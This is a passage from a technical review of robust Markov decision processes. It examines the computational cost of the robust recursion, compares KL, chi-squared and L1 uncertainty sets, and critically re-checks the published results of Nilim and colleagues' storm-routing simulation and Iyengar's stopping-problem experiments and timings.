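Each halving takes one pass over the $n$ entries of the row, so the inner problem takes on the order of $n\log(v_{\max}/\delta)$ operations for an accuracy of $\delta$, as the 2003 paper states. Over $N$ steps, the algorithm allows an error of $\varepsilon/N$ at each step, and the value function grows at most in proportion to $N$. The logarithm is then of order $\log(N/\varepsilon)$, which is the factor by which robustness increases the computation over the ordinary recursion. The paper's conclusion gives $N\log(1/\varepsilon)$ instead, which does not match its analysis. With discounting, the extra factor is $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

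The paper puts the ordinary recursion at $nmN$ operations for $n$ states, $m$ actions and $N$ steps, which seems to leave out the sum over next states. Iyengar counts on the order of $n$ operations for each state and action, which makes the total $n^2mN$. The paper's count for the robust recursion, $nmN\log(N/\varepsilon)$, omits the same factor of $n$, so the comparison still holds.

The logarithmic factor grows slowly but is not always small. With 50 steps, costs of at most 1 per step and an accuracy of 0.01, the method needs about 18 halvings where the ordinary recursion makes one pass. "Practically no extra computing cost" is therefore a fair description of how the work grows with the size of the problem, but it understates the amount of work.

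If the uncertainty set is a finite list of $K$ candidate rows, the inner problem requires no optimization. The planner computes the expected cost under each row and keeps the largest, which multiplies the work by $K$. A finite list suits a few competing forecasts better than sampling error, which doesn't naturally yield a small set of candidates.

In *On the convex formulations of robust Markov decision processes*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2022) offer an alternative to bisection inside the recursion. They add an entropy term and change variables to obtain a convex counterpart to the linear program for ordinary MDPs. This formulation covers entropy-based sets, but its coefficients are so large that Grand-Clément and Petrik present it as a first step towards a tractable formulation.

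### Ellipsoids and other distances

Close to the estimate, the KL divergence is roughly half of $\sum_j (p_j-q_j)^2/q_j$, the chi-squared distance. Limiting this distance to $t$ gives an ellipsoid. If $p$ only has to sum to one, the worst-case cost has a closed form,

$$\sum_j q_jv_j+\sqrt{t\,\mathrm{Var}_q(v)},$$

the mean plus $\sqrt t$ standard deviations of the cost to come. According to Iyengar, the 2002 Berkeley report could solve the problem only in this form, without the requirement that probabilities be non-negative.

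The flaw shows up when a low-cost outcome is rare. Suppose 99 of 100 transitions led to a cost of 100 and one to a cost of 0. With $t=0.0384$, the formula gives a worst-case cost of 100.95, more than any possible outcome, because it assigns the low-cost outcome a probability of about −0.01. The result is still a valid upper bound, but negative entries undermine the proof that repeated passes converge. The absolute values in a row with a negative entry sum to more than one, so a pass may no longer shrink errors by the discount factor.

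Iyengar keeps the non-negativity requirement and solves the problem exactly in order $n\log n$ operations. The worst row gives zero probability to every next state whose cost is below some cutoff. To find the cutoff, he sorts the next states by cost and solves a quadratic equation for each gap between neighbouring costs until a solution falls inside its gap. In the example, this gives the right answer, 100.

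He also proposes a set that limits the $L_1$ distance, $\sum_j|p_j-q_j|$. The worst row then takes probability from the cheapest outcomes and gives it to the most expensive one, until it has moved half the permitted distance. Sorting again dominates the work. Applied to the storm row with the same radius of 0.0192, the sets give these ranges for storm persistence:

| Set | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
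| Likelihood region, $D(f\Vert p)\le\gamma$ | 0.715 | 0.870 |
| Entropy bound, $D(p\Vert q)\le\gamma$ | 0.718 | 0.874 |
| Chi-squared distance at most $\gamma$ | 0.745 | 0.855 |
| $L_1$ distance at most $\sqrt{2\gamma}$ | 0.702 | 0.898 |

The chi-squared set lies inside the entropy set of equal radius, because $D(p\|q)$ never exceeds the chi-squared distance. The smaller set gives nature fewer options and makes the policy less cautious, although Iyengar calls the approximation "conservative". In the storm row, a nominal 95% set covers only about 83%. Doubling the radius corrects most of the shortfall, giving a range of 0.722 to 0.878.

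The $L_1$ set errs in the other direction, since it contains the whole entropy set. Iyengar's radius is $\sqrt{2\ln(2)\,\gamma}$, which is correct for base-2 logarithms. His calibration uses natural logarithms, however, so a set with this radius may be too small to contain the whole entropy set.

He advises against sets based on the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ norms (the ordinary Euclidean distance and the largest single difference). He argues that they have no basis in statistical theory, so it is nearly impossible to choose their size. Grand-Clément and Petrik list efficient methods for both, so computation is not a reason to avoid them. His objection has some merit for the plain $L_2$ norm, which treats an error of 0.01 the same way whether the estimated probability is 0.5 or 0.001. But a planner who sets the radius by cross-validation doesn't need a distribution theory.

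### The price of linking the rows

All these sets constrain each row separately, as the recursion requires, but the statistically best sets often constrain the rows jointly. Li and colleagues point out that, in large samples, the smallest confidence region for a whole transition matrix is an ellipsoid around the maximum likelihood estimate. This ellipsoid links the rows, so it is not rectangular.

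With two rows this hardly matters, because the ellipse has only about 6% less area than the smallest rectangle with the same coverage. But if a policy's cost depends equally on 100 rows, each with one free probability and the same sampling error, the rectangular set allows a worst-case error in the total about three times as large as the ellipsoid does, because it lets every row err in the direction that raises the cost at once.

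Part of this excess can be a real increase in cost. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) built a linked confidence region from a record of past states and actions. Their test case was a machine with eight operating conditions and two repair states. Li and colleagues report that replacing the region with the smallest enclosing set with independent states led to policies that cost up to 30% more under the true probabilities, and up to 60% more when every row was independent. The comparison uses an approximate method for the linked region because no exact one was available.

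Linked sets are hard to compute with. Even for one fixed policy and a set bounded by linear inequalities, deciding whether the worst-case cost exceeds a given number is NP-hard. Li and colleagues' algorithm reaches any desired accuracy, but their bound on the number of iterations grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving the error can take sixteen times as many iterations, whereas bisection needs only one more step. On a grid with 25 cells, their faster method took between five and seven minutes to evaluate a single policy over a linked set.

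On the machine problem, the effort lowered the cost substantially when data were scarce. With 25 unknown probabilities, 500 observations and a 95% region, their policy had a true cost of 6.48, compared with 13.44 for the earlier approximation and 5.98 for the best policy with known probabilities. With 5,000 observations the difference was small, with a cost of 6.29 for their policy and 6.50 for the approximation.

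## The aircraft-routing test and the measured cost of robustness

### A route that depends on the weather

Air traffic planners usually route aircraft around any zone where a storm is forecast, but often the storm never comes. On 19 May 2001, aircraft avoided a huge area of US airspace because of a forecast, and the weather there was fine. Nilim and colleagues attributed about 80% of US air traffic delay in June 2000 and June 2001 to weather. They wanted aircraft to use such zones whenever they turn out to be clear.

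Their model divides time into 15-minute intervals, to match the weather updates. In each interval a storm zone is either on or off, so $m$ zones give $2^m$ weather states. The zones do not move, grow or shrink. Each MDP state combines the weather state with the aircraft's position on a grid of waypoints 8 nautical miles apart. An action is the choice of a waypoint about 15 minutes' flight away. The cost is the distance flown, so at constant speed minimizing cost also minimizes delay. A leg through an active storm has a very high cost, so the aircraft flies one only if it can't avoid it.

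The best solution to this problem is a policy with recourse, which lets the aircraft change course at each update. In the simulated flight, the destination is 360 nautical miles away, and at 480 knots the aircraft covers 120 miles between updates. A single storm zone, 8 miles deep and 384 miles wide, lies across the route 160 miles from the start. If the sky is clear at departure, there is a 25% chance that the zone will be closed in the next interval, so the only safe fixed path goes around it.

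Suppose instead that the aircraft flies straight for 15 minutes, which takes it to 40 miles from the zone, and then receives the new update. Three times out of four the way is clear and there is no delay. Otherwise the aircraft turns toward the corner of the zone and is delayed by about 65%, or 35% if the storm clears by the following update and it can cut across. The average delay is about 15%, compared with 47% for the shortest fixed path around the zone.

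### The published delays

Nilim and colleagues give delays as a percentage of the direct flight. Avoiding the zone altogether causes a 51.5% delay. The ordinary policy's delay is 8.02% if its probabilities are exactly right, but at least 25.1% if they are not. With estimation error, the robust policy has "almost 10% less delay" than the ordinary one. Nilim and colleagues probably mean percentage points, since they also describe the drop from 51.5% to 8.02% as 43.3% less delay. The robust policy's delay would then be roughly 15%.

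The 51.5% delay for avoiding the zone is plausible. It corresponds to a path of 545 miles, while the shortest path round the corner is 529 miles, a delay of 47%. Aircraft in the model turn only at waypoints, and passing one grid row outside the corner already raises the delay to 50.4%.

The 8.02% is harder to explain. The aircraft needs 20 minutes to reach the zone, so it cannot arrive before the second interval. From a clear start, there is a 20% chance of a storm in both the second and third intervals. The aircraft's best option is then to go round. If it waited for the zone to reopen, it would have flown 360 miles by then and still have 200 to go. These cases alone add 9.4% to the average delay. Storms that last only through the second interval add another 1.1%. Even a pilot who knew the weather in advance would therefore have an average delay of about 10.5%, and a flight that started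 with a storm in the zone would do worse. Some setting in the simulation must have differed from the published description.

### How much uncertainty the test assumed

Nilim and colleagues plot the delays against $-\beta$, where $\beta$ is the lowest log-likelihood that a transition matrix may have and still belong to the uncertainty set. For their storm counts, the highest possible log-likelihood is

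$$80\log 0.8+20\log 0.2+25\log 0.25+75\log 0.75\approx-106.3$$

in natural logarithms. A 95% region for the two rows allows a shortfall of 3.0, so its limit is about −109.3. The horizontal axis of the plot runs from 60 to 260, and most of that range seems to lie far outside any reasonable confidence region. At 260, nature could raise the chance that a storm forms in clear sky from 25% to about 94%.

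The plot may use another scale, since no matrix is likely enough to belong to the set at values below 106. But switching to base 10 or base 2 logarithms does not solve the problem. In base 10, the 95% limit would be about −47.5, which puts the whole plot outside the region. In base 2, it would be about −157.6, still well short of the plot's right-hand end.

Robustness within a 95% region could reduce delay only slightly in a simpler version of the flight, where the pilot chooses a heading for the first 15 minutes and then goes round the zone if there is a storm. The best heading is about 12 degrees off the direct line if the chance of a storm is 25%, and about 17 degrees if it is 34%, the upper end of the 95% range for that row of the transition matrix. If the true chance is 34%, the more cautious heading reduces delay by only about 0.2 percentage points, and it adds about the same amount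 if the original 25% estimate was right. A reduction of ten points would require a storm chance above 90%.

This calculation does not show what happened in the simulation, which evidently used different settings. But it suggests that the published gain depends on very large errors in the probabilities, or on some feature of the set-up that Nilim and colleagues did not describe. They also do not say whether the delays are averages over simulated flights or worst cases over the uncertainty set. If they are worst cases, the robust policy could hardly do worse than the ordinary one.

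The simulation offers some support for Nilim and El Ghaoui's claim that a crude guess at the level of uncertainty is good enough, because the robust policy did better over a wide range of sizes for the uncertainty set. But the simulation covers one scenario with one storm and no real flights.

Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong soon moved to richer models in *Multi-Aircraft Routing and Traffic Flow Management under Uncertainty*. They call the on/off storm model "rather simplistic" and note that routing one aircraft at a time cannot fully solve real traffic problems. They let each storm affect all or part of its zone, and they add limits on crowding and rules to keep aircraft apart.

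In *Algorithms for Air Traffic Flow Management under Stochastic Environments*, Nilim and El Ghaoui simulated this model with two aircraft. Planning both routes together cut the extra distance by about 63% compared with avoiding the zone. Planning them in order of priority cut it by about 57%, but took 8.31 seconds, compared with 7.46 minutes for planning them together. Both methods treat the transition probabilities as known, so the results support recourse but do not test robustness further.

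### Iyengar's stopping problems

Iyengar tested robust policies on random stopping problems. At each step, the decision maker either stops and collects a reward or pays to continue, after which the state changes at random. He generated a transition matrix, simulated a long record from it and estimated the matrix from that record. He then built entropy sets around the estimates at confidence levels from 5% to 95%. The problems had 100 states and 10 steps, or 200 states and 20 steps.

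At 95% confidence, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary policy when the estimated matrix was exactly right. Its worst-case value was more than 2.5 times that of the ordinary policy. According to Iyengar, this is because the two policies differ in only a few critical states, where a different action gives much better protection.

These effects are large for the amount of data. In the problems with 100 states, the record averaged about 10,000 transitions per state. With that much data, a 95% entropy set lets nature shift the expected value of the next step by only about a ninth of a standard deviation. Iyengar shows three runs and calls the experiments "quite preliminary", so it is hard to know how typical these results are.

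The ratio of worst-case values is also a poor measure of the gain, because it depends on where zero is set on the reward scale. Suppose the two worst-case values are 25 and 10, a ratio of 2.5. Adding 100 to every stopping and final reward changes no decision, since the decision maker collects exactly one of these rewards, but the ratio falls to 125/110, or about 1.14.

The formula for the ordinary policy's worst case also contains a slip. As printed, it takes the better of stopping and continuing at every step, which is the robust recursion and would make the ratio exactly 1. Since the ratio reached 2.5, Iyengar's program presumably used the ordinary policy's actions instead.

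More seriously, Iyengar did not report how either policy performed on the true matrix, even though he had generated it himself. His two measures show how much performance the robust policy loses if the estimate is exactly right and how much it gains if the true matrix is the worst one in the uncertainty set, but most planners face something between these two cases.

### Measured run times

In the routing simulation, the ordinary algorithm took 3.83 seconds and the robust one took 8.32, or 2.2 times as long. This was an easy case for the robust algorithm because, with one storm, each row of the weather matrix has only two entries. The worst row is then always one of two extremes, and a program could compute both in advance. The ratio is therefore weak evidence of how much slower the robust algorithm would be on problems with long rows.

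Iyengar's timings cover larger problems, with chi-squared sets, 10 actions per state and a discount factor of 0.9. At 500 states, robust value iteration (repeated passes of the recursion) took about 8.8 seconds, compared with 4.7 for the ordinary version, and the confidence level made almost no difference. A separate set of runs varied the number of states, with these average times for value iteration:

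| States | Ordinary (seconds) | Robust (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 400 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 33.3 | 84.0 | 2.5 |
| 2,000 | 136.4 | 649.5 | 4.8 |

Both versions needed about 154 passes at every size, so the whole difference comes from the time per pass. For policy iteration, the ratio at 2,000 states was 5.8.

In theory, the ratio should grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of states. Between 400 and 2,000 states, that logarithm rises by 27%, while the measured ratio more than triples. Iyengar still considers the results consistent with the theory because the robust times stay below the ordinary times multiplied by the logarithm. This test is loose because the multiplier at 2,000 states is 7.6. He notices that the two curves seem to converge, and if the trend continued, they would cross at around 4,000 states.

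The robust version does more arithmetic in each pass, so its shorter running time at 200 states may come from how Iyengar wrote the code or how MATLAB ran it. He warns that both programs need optimizing before anyone can fully trust the times.

Later software has made robust planning much faster. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, solve problems with a million states in under a minute. Their program finds the worst row directly, while an earlier solver first listed every corner of each uncertainty set. On one model, a frozen lake of 100 by 100 squares, their program took 12 seconds and the earlier solver had not finished after 15 minutes. These times compare only robust solvers and do not show how long it would have taken to solve an ordinary MDP.

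Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, make that comparison for sets that link the actions within a state. They find that solving robust problems is "often only a logarithmic factor slower" than solving ordinary ones. They also describe a 2021 method by Derman and colleagues that takes almost the same time as ordinary planning, but it allows rows with negative entries and rows that do not sum to one.

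The early programs took about two to five times as long on all but the smallest problems, so "practically no extra computing cost" is too strong a description of them. For the simulated pilot, though, the extra 4.5 seconds hardly matter, because the next weather update is 15 minutes away.

The number of storms is a much bigger obstacle. Each additional storm doubles both the number of weather states and the length of every row, so the main calculation grows about fourfold, which is more than the increase caused by robustness in the simulation. Even if the robust run time only doubled with each storm, ten storms would have taken Nilim and colleagues' computer about 71 minutes, by which time four new weather updates would have arrived. They nevertheless consider their algorithm fast enough for real-time use with around ten storms.
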